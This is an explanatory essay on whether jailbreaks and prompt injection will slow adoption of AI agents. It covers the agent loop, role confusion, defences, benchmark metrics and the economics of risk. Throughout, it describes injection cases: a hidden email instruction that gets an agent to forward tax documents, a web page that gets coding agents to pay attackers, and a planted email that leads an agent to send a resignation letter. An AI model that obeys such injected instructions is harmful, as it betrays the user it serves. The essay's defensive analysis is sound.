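# Will jailbreaks and prompt injection block the adoption of AI agents?

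## How jailbreaks and prompt injections work against AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code terminal. A chatbot answers with text, but an agent built on the same model can book a flight, edit a file or send a message. OpenAI's Codex, for example, writes and changes software, while ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome click and type inside the user's own browser.

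Jailbreaks and prompt injections both attack agents through ordinary language. A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. A prompt injection is instructions that a third party places in content the agent reads, meant to turn the agent against its user's intent. Both also work on chatbots, where the usual harm is bad text. An agent can be made to take a high-stakes action, one that is hard or impossible to undo, such as making a payment, deleting files or releasing private data. People who build, buy and attack these systems disagree about how much this weakness will slow the adoption of agents, and much of that disagreement stems from how agents process text.

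### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the cycle that Codex and most other agents follow. The software around the model, called the harness, combines the user's instruction with the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for software to perform an action or fetch data. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

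The model only produces text. Other software opens the files and sends the emails, so that software can block those actions. The prompt grows as the agent works. In Codex, each new prompt contains the whole previous one, so a hostile paragraph that the agent read at step three is still there at step thirty, unless the harness has condensed the history to save space.

### One stream of text

The items in a prompt carry labels. In OpenAI's interface these are roles, ranked by priority: system, developer, user, assistant. But before the model processes the prompt, software converts it into one sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for words and pieces of words. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens". The labels survive the conversion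 only as more tokens. Developers train models to give some labels more weight than others, so the ranking is a learned tendency that no code enforces.

Older software had a similar problem and largely fixed it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine can never interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C writes for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a language model has no way to enforce this separation, because all it does is predict the next token from all the text so far. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that someone without the model's privileges can get it to use those privileges on their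 behalf.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how closely a model's internal sense of who is speaking follows the role labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to tell which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was identical, the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Passages of the model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user input. The style of the text therefore affected the model's perception of the role more than the tag did. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000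 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

That is good evidence for the mechanism, though it has limits. In the same experiments, plain injections succeeded only 0–2% of the time in all models but one, so training clearly offers some protection. Ye and colleagues think models have memorised familiar attacks but still cannot tell who is speaking. They may be right, but testing this with probes requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading commercial models.

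Reliable labels would not fully solve the problem either, because users often want the agent to act on what it reads. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a widely used test of agent security, include a task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to get the payee and the amount from the file. An agent that never acted on what it read would be safe but of little use, because it could not do tasks like this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call such tasks context-dependent, and found that many defences look effective mainly because the usual tests leave them out.

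### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the system to break the developer's rules. The output may then help harm other people. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker may never have had access to the system.

In June 2026, a US government directive forced Anthropic to disable its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to a company statement reproduced in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic understood the reason to be a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, which consisted essentially of asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. No third party had planted any instructions. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the government's report, thought the model had worked as intended. Whether a request counts as a jailbreak therefore depends on where a developer or government draws the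 line.

In *Prompt injection*, a collected series of posts, Willison (2025) has argued since March 2024 that people who confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection choose the wrong protection. A filter against jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects, such as recipes for weapons. An injected request to forward some sales figures looks like an ordinary task, and the only thing wrong with it is that a stranger wrote it, so a detector trained on jailbreaks may well let it through. Similarly, taking away an agent's ability to send email protects its user from theft but doesn't stop a user from getting the model to explain something dangerous.

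Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Many chat products state their safety rules in the prompt, where a user's text can compete with them, and an attacker can sometimes jailbreak a detector that is itself a language model. The terms also overlap, because Willison's original definition of prompt injection covers any mixing of trusted and untrusted text, including text that a user types into an application to override its instructions. Many writers therefore call the third-party version "indirect prompt injection".

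Prompt injection is usually the more direct worry for someone deciding whether to adopt an agent, because the buyer is the victim. Jailbreaks matter more to a company that offers an agent to the public, because strangers can then try to jailbreak it. A jailbreak by an unrelated party can also cause everyone who relies on a model to lose access to it, as happened in June 2026.

### A worked example: the unread email

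OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an agent to summarise the key points of their unread email. One of the messages contains a request to forward the user's tax documents to an address that an attacker controls.

The attack would start when the model calls a tool to get the unread messages and the harness appends them, including the hostile one, to the prompt. If the model treats the hostile message as an instruction, it next calls a tool to search for tax documents, and the harness returns them. The model then calls a tool to email the documents, and the harness sends the email. After that, the model may finish the summary, in which case the user has no reason to suspect anything.

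Opening the message might not reveal the attack. In a similar example, Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a message that looks like a vendor inquiry but contains instructions in white text, which an agent reads but a person does not see. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda has found real phishing emails with hidden instructions aimed at AI assistants.

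There are six places to stop the attack.

1. Before the task starts, the user or operator can limit what the agent is able to reach. Security engineers call this least privilege: only the access that the present task needs. A summary needs permission to read the inbox. Without a tool for sending, the agent cannot complete the theft, whatever the model does.
2. When the message arrives, a detector can scan it before the model processes it. Anthropic runs classifiers over all untrusted content, meaning anything that neither the user nor the operator wrote or vouches for, and adjusts the model's behaviour when they flag an attack.
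3. When the model processes the message, training can lead it to ignore the instruction. Anthropic plants injections in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model for refusing them. Developers can also mark outside text as data, which helps somewhat, or use a probe to look for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity.
4. When the model requests the search or the email, ordinary code can check the request against a rule. David C passes on one such rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. A stranger may not search the tax folder, so for the moment neither may the agent. Information-flow control is a finer version, in which software labels data by origin and sensitivity and code enforces where each label may go.
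5. Before the email leaves, the agent can ask the user. OpenAI designs its agents to request confirmation for consequential actions such as purchases and outgoing email. This works if the user actually reads the request.
6. Afterwards, logs can reveal what happened. They will not bring the documents back. But attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, as David C points out, and failed tool calls may give away the early attempts.

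Data theft is easy to block when the user only wants a summary, because the agent can write one without the send tool. But if the user asks the agent to find a travel itinerary and forward the flight number to a partner, the agent needs the same search and send tools that the theft uses. Removing either tool would also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

Agents are also more vulnerable when the user's request is broad. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review email and do whatever is necessary, because wide latitude makes it easier for hostile content to influence the agent. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, reports that on banking tasks, with an older Google model and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user had delegated the most and 13.9% where the user had specified the task fully.

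### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison described a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. The email assistant meets all three because it can access the tax documents, read the stranger's message and send email.

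People tend to underestimate how many things besides email can serve as the external channel. A tool that can request a web page or load an image can send out stolen data in the address it requests, and a link that the user clicks can do the same. Willison notes that when researchers have reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors have usually responded by blocking the external channel. Users who assemble their own agents have no vendor to do this for them. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to combine tools from different sources, and even a single tool can be enough to make an attack possible. Willison's example is a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

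The trifecta covers only theft, as Willison has acknowledged. Other attacks steal nothing. For example, an automated attacker that OpenAI built to test Atlas planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. In October 2025 Meta proposed a wider version, the Agents Rule of Two. It expands the private data element to include sensitive systems, and the external communication element to include the power to change state. Under this rule, an agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run without supervision. Willison liked the rule, but objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. Meta then changed the label for pairs of properties in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

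### What the numbers measure

Most of the evidence about these attacks is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Debenedetti and colleagues built simulated email, messaging, banking and travel accounts with 97 user tasks, and paired the tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases. They used code rather than a language model to check the accounts after each run for the attacker's action, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool a model judging the result.

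Success rates per attempt and per scenario can differ greatly, because one scenario can include many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

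The measured success rate of attacks also depends on what counts as success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) separates strict success, where the agent completes the attacker's goal with the right details, from a relaxed count that includes botched attempts. In the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell for the attacks under its default instructions, but this overstated its resistance because it often put off vaguely worded financial actions of any kind. The researchers had to instruct it to act without asking for clarification before they could test it properly. Incompetence can also make a model look more resistant than it is. In 2024 Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack, perhaps because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too.

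Evaluations therefore also need to measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that an agent completes, whether or not it is under attack. *CT0* (2026) tested two guard models that were nearly equal on attack success but far apart on utility. With no guard, the agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. The first guard cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. With the second guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

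Much of the lost utility comes from false positives, where a detector flags harmless content or legitimate actions as an attack. *AutoDojo* tested a detector named PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent Chinese model. Static attacks, which come from a fixed list written before the defence under test, succeeded less than 10% of the time against the model alone and 0% of the time with PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of tasks completed with no attack present from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on how the target and its defences respond, succeeded 8.2% of the time even with PIGuard.

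## The case that attacks will block agents from high-stakes work

Since no known defence stops every attack, some security researchers conclude that nobody should trust agents with work where a single failure would do serious damage. A few have predicted that nobody will use agents for such work.

Zico Kolter (2025) called prompt injection "the single blocker to a widespread adoption of agents" in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*. He argued that no company will use an agent that usually works fine but sometimes uploads the company's private financial statements to the public internet. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on OpenAI's board and co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models and sells protection for them.

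In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier responded to a demonstration of an attack on ChatGPT. A user asked for a summary of a meeting, but a document that a stranger had shared to the user's Google Drive made the model search for secret access keys instead. "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", Schneier wrote, and he thought this should make everybody stop and think before deploying any agent.

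In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, applied the argument to governments. Its researchers Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked coding agents to check open-source software for security holes, and showed that the software's author could use the check to run hostile code on the user's machine. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack worked on standard installations of Claude Code and Codex when the user had let the agent approve its own commands. AI Now concluded that governments adopting such tools for cyber defence "must reconsider their deployment".

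### What "block" can mean

People who say that attacks will block agents may mean any of three outcomes. Under refusal, buyers keep agents out of high-stakes work altogether. Under delay, buyers deploy agents there years later than the agents' abilities alone would allow. Under confinement, buyers deploy agents now but restrict them to narrow tasks or have a person approve each important step. The commercial difference between these outcomes is large. For example, a company that lets an agent prepare payments for a clerk to approve has confined the agent, but may still save most of the clerk's time.

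Kolter was describing a delay, though his sentence sounds like a refusal. In the same talk he said "We don't know how to fix it yet", but added that he had "very good line of sight" to more robust systems, partly because AI companies have an obvious business reason to build them. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) likewise expects agents to take years to become acceptably secure, and calls AI far too powerful to abandon.

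David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mostly recommends that developers use ordinary code to restrict what an LLM system can do. He adds that if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the system "may not be a good use case for LLMs". AI Now comes closest to rejecting agents outright. It advises against using them in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure, and against any agent that reads untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems. Taken literally, that advice would rule out much of the ordinary use of Codex and Claude Code.

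### The argument

The reasoning behind all of these positions has roughly four steps:

1. Models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
2. An attacker needs only one success, while the defender must stop every attempt.
3. The damage that a hijacked agent can do grows with its powers.
4. A prudent buyer therefore withholds the powers that make agents valuable.

**Instructions and data.** Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's own reasoning raised attack success against leading models from near zero to 60%. There is little dispute about the mechanism, but people disagree about whether the weakness is permanent. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate it. Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs", because each proposed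 fix gives attackers something new to exploit. If developers mark outside text with delimiters, attackers can write delimiters too, and if they add a second model to check the first, attackers can target both. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), Schneier and Raghavan say that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

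This evidence gives good reason to doubt that a patch is coming, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible, and most of it concerns current architectures.

Sander Schulhoff, who ran the prompt injection competition HackAPrompt, gives a reason to expect agents to be harder to protect than chatbots. A developer can train a model never to discuss bombs, but training it to send email in some situations and not in others is much harder, because the legitimate request and the attack end in the same action. In his late 2025 essay *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, Schulhoff reports that agents were much easier to attack in his studies, probably for this reason.

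**An attacker needs only one success.** *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month-long contest in which red teamers tried to get agents to violate their policies. The red teamers made more than 2 million attempts. They succeeded in only about one chat in 25, but they made every agent violate a policy at least once.

Attackers can keep trying, so a defence has to be extremely good. For small risks, the tolerable success rate per attempt is roughly the total risk the owner accepts divided by the number of attempts. Suppose an agent faces 10,000 hostile messages a year, and its owner wants at most a 1% chance that any of them works. Each message can then have at most about a one-in-a-million chance of working. A detector that catches 99% of attacks, as Schulhoff says some vendors promise, would let through 10,000 times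 too many if the model behind it resisted none of them.

Schulhoff also reports that attackers in his live contests kept going until they got through the detectors, even when it took them longer. This is better evidence than his argument from the number of possible prompts, which he puts at a one followed by a million zeros for a model like GPT-5. That is too many to test in the lifetime of the universe, so he argues that a claim to catch 99% of them means little. But nobody can test every possible input to ordinary software either, and what matters is how much work an attacker has to do to find an input that succeeds. Repairs also tend not to last. Schulhoff says a model can't be patched the way a software bug can, and gives the example of Perplexity's Comet browser. Its makers announced a fix for a reported injection, but the problem persisted, and then the same thing happened again.

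Attackers do have an advantage over defenders, but the slogan overstates it. As the unread email example showed, an attack requires more than fooling the model, and a defender who can stop it at several points does not need a perfect defense at any one of them. The contest also counted policy violations, many of which would have done a real company little harm.

David C's rule of thumb is to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Rescorla similarly recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious", so that the damage is limited only by the capabilities it is given. But he writes that those same capabilities make the agent worth having. Raghavan and Schneier likewise argue that an agent is useful because it can draw on the whole web, which includes content from attackers.

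Taking tools away also doesn't stop attacks on the agent's judgement. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides an instruction in their CV to approve it. Rescorla cites 18 academic papers in which a researcher found hidden prompts, including instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper. It is not clear that they worked. But a system that recommends whom to hire or which paper to publish can do harm without any tools.

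**The prudent buyer.** Raghavan and Schneier describe the buyer's choice as "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two". A fast, smart agent has no time to verify what it reads. A smart, secure agent checks everything slowly because, in their view, AI cannot do the checking. A fast, secure agent has deliberately limited capabilities. If they are right, buyers who insist on security have to accept agents that are either slow or limited.

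Their trilemma is about verifying inputs, though, and ordinary code can check a requested payment against a list of approved payees in milliseconds. This check doesn't help when the task involves a new payee, but it allows some useful work to be both fast and fairly secure.

AI Now also rejects the compromise of giving an agent its powers and having a person approve each use of them. It argues that people under time pressure tend to trust automated suggestions and tire of approval requests until they approve everything, which leaves the agent effectively unsupervised. If that is right, agents have to be confined mainly by withholding access. Apostol Vassilev, a security specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises in Tanium's *Protect Your Prompts* allowing an agent "the least amount of access that you can possibly get away with". He also thinks it will basically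 never be possible to secure language models.

### From insecure to unused

The first three steps, which are about technology, are fairly well supported, but the fourth is about what people will do and does not follow from them. Even if nobody can prevent attacks in general, agents can be worth using for a given task if the expected losses are smaller than the gains. Companies already use email, which brings them fraud every day, and employ people who fall for it.

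In Latent Space's *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a June 2026 interview, Kolter and his co-founder Matt Fredrikson describe a Gray Swan contest that compared people with AI agents. Attackers tried either to deceive a person doing tasks in a web browser or to hijack an agent doing the same tasks through prompt injection. Skilled attackers deceived the people 60 to 70% of the time. Some models were very easy to hijack, but a couple of others were hijacked only a handful of times. Fredrikson does not conclude that those models are safer than people, because leading models still fall for crude tricks that no person would. Kolter adds that a company's staff do not all share one weakness, whereas many companies run the same few models, so one good attack could work on all of them. This shared weakness is a stronger reason to think attacks will block agents than the fact that agents are imperfect.

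Kolter now sounds more optimistic. In the same interview, he says that people use AI very productively despite its vulnerabilities, as they do ordinary software, and that he expects this to continue. He may have changed his view after seeing sixteen months of adoption. But his company sells protection for agents, and both his 2025 warning and his 2026 reassurance are good for its business.

The lack of really damaging attacks so far is also awkward evidence for the prediction. Schulhoff attributed it in part to how few organisations had deployed agents, and in part to agents being "not that good yet". Vassilev also gives the first explanation, and expects attacks to multiply with mass deployment. If they are right, the lack of disasters is little evidence that agents are secure, which helps the argument. But both men predict that the harm will come after buyers deploy agents, and buyers would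 refuse to deploy them only if they foresaw that harm.

Schulhoff tells companies to use AI, and he thinks attacks will not be a concern in 99% of deployments, including chatbots without tools and agents that run code in a sealed environment with no access to outside data. He worries about systems such as an assistant that both reads and sends email.

Many buyers are also less prudent than the argument assumes. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) that prompt injection could hamper the development of AI, but he also said, "Most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them". Fredrikson reports that engineers at large companies press their employers to allow OpenClaw, a personal agent with very broad access, for fear of falling behind. AI Now urges governments to reconsider, but it also describes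 them as racing to adopt, which is some evidence that they are not holding back. Surveys and incident records, covered later, are a better test than these impressions.

Some companies also seem to be delaying the release of agents. Customers have often come to Gray Swan after releasing an agent and running into trouble, but in the months before the interview Fredrikson saw more of them stop before release because they realised they needed protection first.

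### The precedent of SQL injection

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection mainly to warn that the fix for SQL injection will not work for prompt injection. His history of SQL injection is also relevant to whether a known flaw stops people from adopting a technology. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s. The attacks peaked around 2010, and by then SQL databases were a core part of many websites, few of which had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites. David C fears that companies will likewise build AI into most applications and then suffer a wave of breaches.

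Companies put databases holding passwords and customer records on the web despite a serious and well-documented weakness. This precedent is evidence against companies refusing to use agents for high-stakes work, and weaker evidence against them delaying it.

The precedent is a weaker guide to what happens after the breaches. A company whose website had leaked its database could switch to parameterised queries and keep all the site's features. Fredrikson makes the same point about memory errors in older programming languages, where a programmer who finds the error knows how to fix it, and says that AI security has not reached that stage. A company whose agent has leaked its files can retrain the model or add a detector, but an adaptive attacker may get past both. The only sure remedy is to remove some of the agent's access, which makes the agent less valuable. Buyers might therefore adopt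 agents quickly and restrict them later, after suffering a breach. Kolter expects a major breach and says it will not shock anyone.

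## The case that agents will spread despite the attacks

Many people expect agents to spread, even into high-stakes work, although they accept that no defence stops every attack. Some of them think companies can make attacks rare and difficult enough to tolerate, as banks have done with fraud. Others, including several security researchers who are very worried about the attacks, think agents will spread while they are still insecure, because the benefits are immediate while the losses come later or fall on someone else.

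### Treating attacks like fraud

In December 2025 OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams, but it still expected real-world risk to fall. It uses an automated attacker to look for new attacks and hopes to fix each one before criminals find it, which would make attacks steadily more expensive. It wants people to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security.

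Schneier has moved some way towards this position since writing in 2025 that no agentic system was secure against these attacks. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), he still calls prevention impossible in the general case, but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases". He was commenting on tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the model also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

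Defences can also make the remaining attacks more expensive. *SecPO* (2026) describes a training method that cut attack success against Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, by about a factor of ten. The mean cost of finding a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. That might deter someone hoping to steal a few dollars, but it won't deter someone after a company's customer records. An attacker who can reuse the attack on other targets pays the $35 only once.

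The comparison with fraud and phishing is popular in the security industry. KnowBe4's *Prompt Injection and the Rise of Agentic Risk* describes prompt injection as phishing aimed at the AI, and cites Verizon's finding that 62% of data breaches in its 2026 report involved people. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko made the general argument long before agents existed. His *Economics, psychology, and sociology of security* (2003) predicted that insecurity would not be "a fatal impediment" to information technology, and that society needed only "speed bumps" to keep attacks manageable. His best example is the fax signature. Anyone could copy a signature onto another document without leaving a trace on the fax, yet businesses everywhere came to rely on faxed signatures. Phone records and paper trails made fraud hard to get away with, and unexpected large transfers attracted scrutiny.

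But Odlyzko also notes that people did not use faxes for the final contract on a house. If agents follow the same path, they will be used everywhere but kept out of the largest transactions.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with phishing misleading. Companies can train their staff to resist phishing, which exploits human weaknesses such as inattention, but only the developer can fix the model flaw that prompt injection exploits. The article therefore argues that OpenAI is shifting responsibility onto users. That complaint is fair, but it matters less to a buyer, who mainly needs to know how often attacks succeed and how much damage they do.

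A bigger problem for the comparison is that many of the speed bumps are people. Odlyzko gives the example of a neighbour whom you ask to let in the plumber. The neighbour would probably let in an electrician too, but would call the police if the two of them started carrying out your furniture. Models are worse at noticing when something is out of place. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water, a request that a human worker would have laughed at. Replacing a clerk with an agent therefore also removes the clerk's suspicion, unless somebody builds a substitute. Schneier (2019) had already made a related point in *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, replying to a later essay by Odlyzko that security's good record so far might not last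 as systems become more automated and autonomous.

### Spreading while still insecure

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer but gave in after two hours, because the agent "seems to really do reasonable things". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman admits he broke his own AI security rule*, Altman expects other users to do the same. He worries that because agents are convenient and rarely fail, people will drift into trusting them before the necessary security exists, even though some failures may be catastrophic.

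The security researcher Johann Rehberger calls this the normalisation of deviance. Diane Vaughan coined the term for what happens when an organisation ignores a safety rule, gets away with it and gradually stops following it. People have partly blamed the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on this habit. Rehberger writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

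Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year. He includes himself among the people who run these agents with almost unlimited access and feel a little safer each time nothing goes wrong. He also admits that every six months he has predicted a headline-grabbing attack, and that it keeps not happening. His record doesn't tell us much about which view is right, because we would expect a run of quiet years both if the risk is manageable and if a disaster is coming.

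Habit is only part of the explanation, because insecure products can also be good business. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares fraud at cash machines in different countries. When a bank disputed a customer's complaint in the United States, it had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. That was almost impossible, so banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security. Anderson also argues that if the first software company to win users tends to keep them, it is perfectly rational for a company to ship an insecure product early and fix it by version three.

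*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents. In its model, companies spend on checking their agents' work in proportion to their liability for the agents' failures. As that liability approaches zero, they cut spending on checks to the minimum and deploy large numbers of unmonitored agents.

### The break-even condition

A simple inequality helps to show what both arguments depend on. An agent is worth using for a task when

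*V* > *q* × *p* × *L*

Here *V* is the value of having the agent do the task, minus the cost of running the agent and any defences. The agent meets an attack in a share *q* of tasks, the attack succeeds with probability *p*, and a successful attack causes a loss of *L*.

In a hypothetical example, a company's agent handles emails from suppliers and saves $2 of staff time on each. One email in 1,000 contains an attack, and 2% of attacks succeed, so one email in 50,000 carries a successful attack. If the worst result is a misdirected payment of $500, the expected loss is at most one cent per email, far less than the $2 saved, so the company should use the agent.

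Now suppose the same agent can reach the company's whole customer database, and losing the database would cost $200 million. The expected loss is then $4,000 per email, while the agent saves only $2. To break even, the company would have to cut the attackers' success rate from 2% to 0.001%.

The average also doesn't show that the loss comes all at once. At 10,000 emails a year, the company has about an 18% chance of losing the database within the year, and if that bankrupts it in March, it never gets the savings it would have made by December. For this reason, *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) argues that adoption depends both on how good the AI is and on whether firms can absorb the losses that remain when it fails.

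People who expect insecure agents to spread would point out that the company counts only its own losses. Suppose customers bear nearly all of the $200 million and the company bears $50,000. The company's expected loss is then $1 per email, so it will use the agent and come out ahead, while its customers lose thousands of dollars per email on average.

### Attackers respond to adoption

The main objection to this calculation is that *q* and *L* can change. Attackers target agents that are common and powerful, so as adoption grows, the risk may rise above the level that looked acceptable to the first thousand buyers.

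*q* appears to be rising. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents. The security company Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Detections can include tests and false positives, and one company's customers may not be typical. But even if *q* in the supplier example were 1% rather than 0.1%, the expected loss in the $500 case would be only ten cents, so agents can remain worth using for small-loss tasks even if attacks become much more common.

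Attackers can also make agents more likely to encounter their attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on the open web. In both, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search rankings. One page posed as software documentation and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key by sending the attacker cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running 26 different models, and four of them paid. In the other campaign, a fake version of a cryptocurrency site fooled two models, but not when Zscaler also gave them the real site to compare. So *p* depends heavily on the model and on what else it can see.

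A single attack can also hit many copies of the same agent. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studied trading agents that read news feeds. One false news item, which cost less than a cent to write, could make an agent with $20,000 to invest place orders worth about $16,000 in whichever direction the attacker chose. The attacker's estimated profit from trading ahead of those orders was only about $10 per agent, too little to make attacking a single agent worthwhile. But each extra victim cost nothing, so with 10,000 agents on the same feed, the same item would create $160 million of orders and $100,000 of profit. This assumes that every agent reads the item and acts on it, which is unlikely if they run different models. Still, an attack that isn't worthwhile against one agent may become so once agents are popular, and the losses would then come all at once.

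*L* may grow as well, because companies tend to give better agents more access. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, *α*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. The firm's profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*

The first two terms are the gain from deployment, which depends on the AI's capability, *θ*, and the organisation's readiness to use it, *μ*. The fraction *α*/(*α* + *d*) is the chance of a breach, and *λαθ* is the damage, where *λ* is the severity of breaches. Damage increases with capability because Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems more access than their controls can safely contain.

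If the firm spends the most profitable amount on security, and *λθ* is at least 1, its best level of deployment is *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *λ* and *μ* are both 4. Raising capability from 1 to 4 then cuts the best level of deployment from 2 to 1, and raising it to 9 brings deployment back to 2. When breaches are very costly, better AI can therefore lead a careful firm to use less of it, at least for a while, which Choi calls a "deployment paradox".

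The paradox disappears if companies give each agent only the access its task requires. Many companies have not done this yet. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave agents more access than necessary.

### Capping the loss

The usual reply is that the company partly controls *L*. In the supplier example, with the original attack rates, the agent is worth using as long as a successful attack costs less than $100,000. To reduce *L*, the company could keep the agent away from the customer database and limit the payments it can make.

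OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. In one example, an email about a staff restructuring asked ChatGPT to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The email read like ordinary office correspondence, and the attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI thinks filters usually miss attacks like this because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie.

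It therefore suggests treating an agent like a customer service worker. Companies expect some customers to lie to get refunds, so their software limits how much a worker can refund. Similarly, when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate check can block the transmission or show the user exactly what would be sent.

A cap works well for refunds, which are small and easy to count, but the company needs to limit the total as well as each payment, or an attacker can repeat the attack. Caps work less well when the valuable task is itself dangerous. A company can't cap the loss from an agent that approves large transfers without also limiting the transfers, and leaked medical records have no obvious equivalent of a $50 limit.

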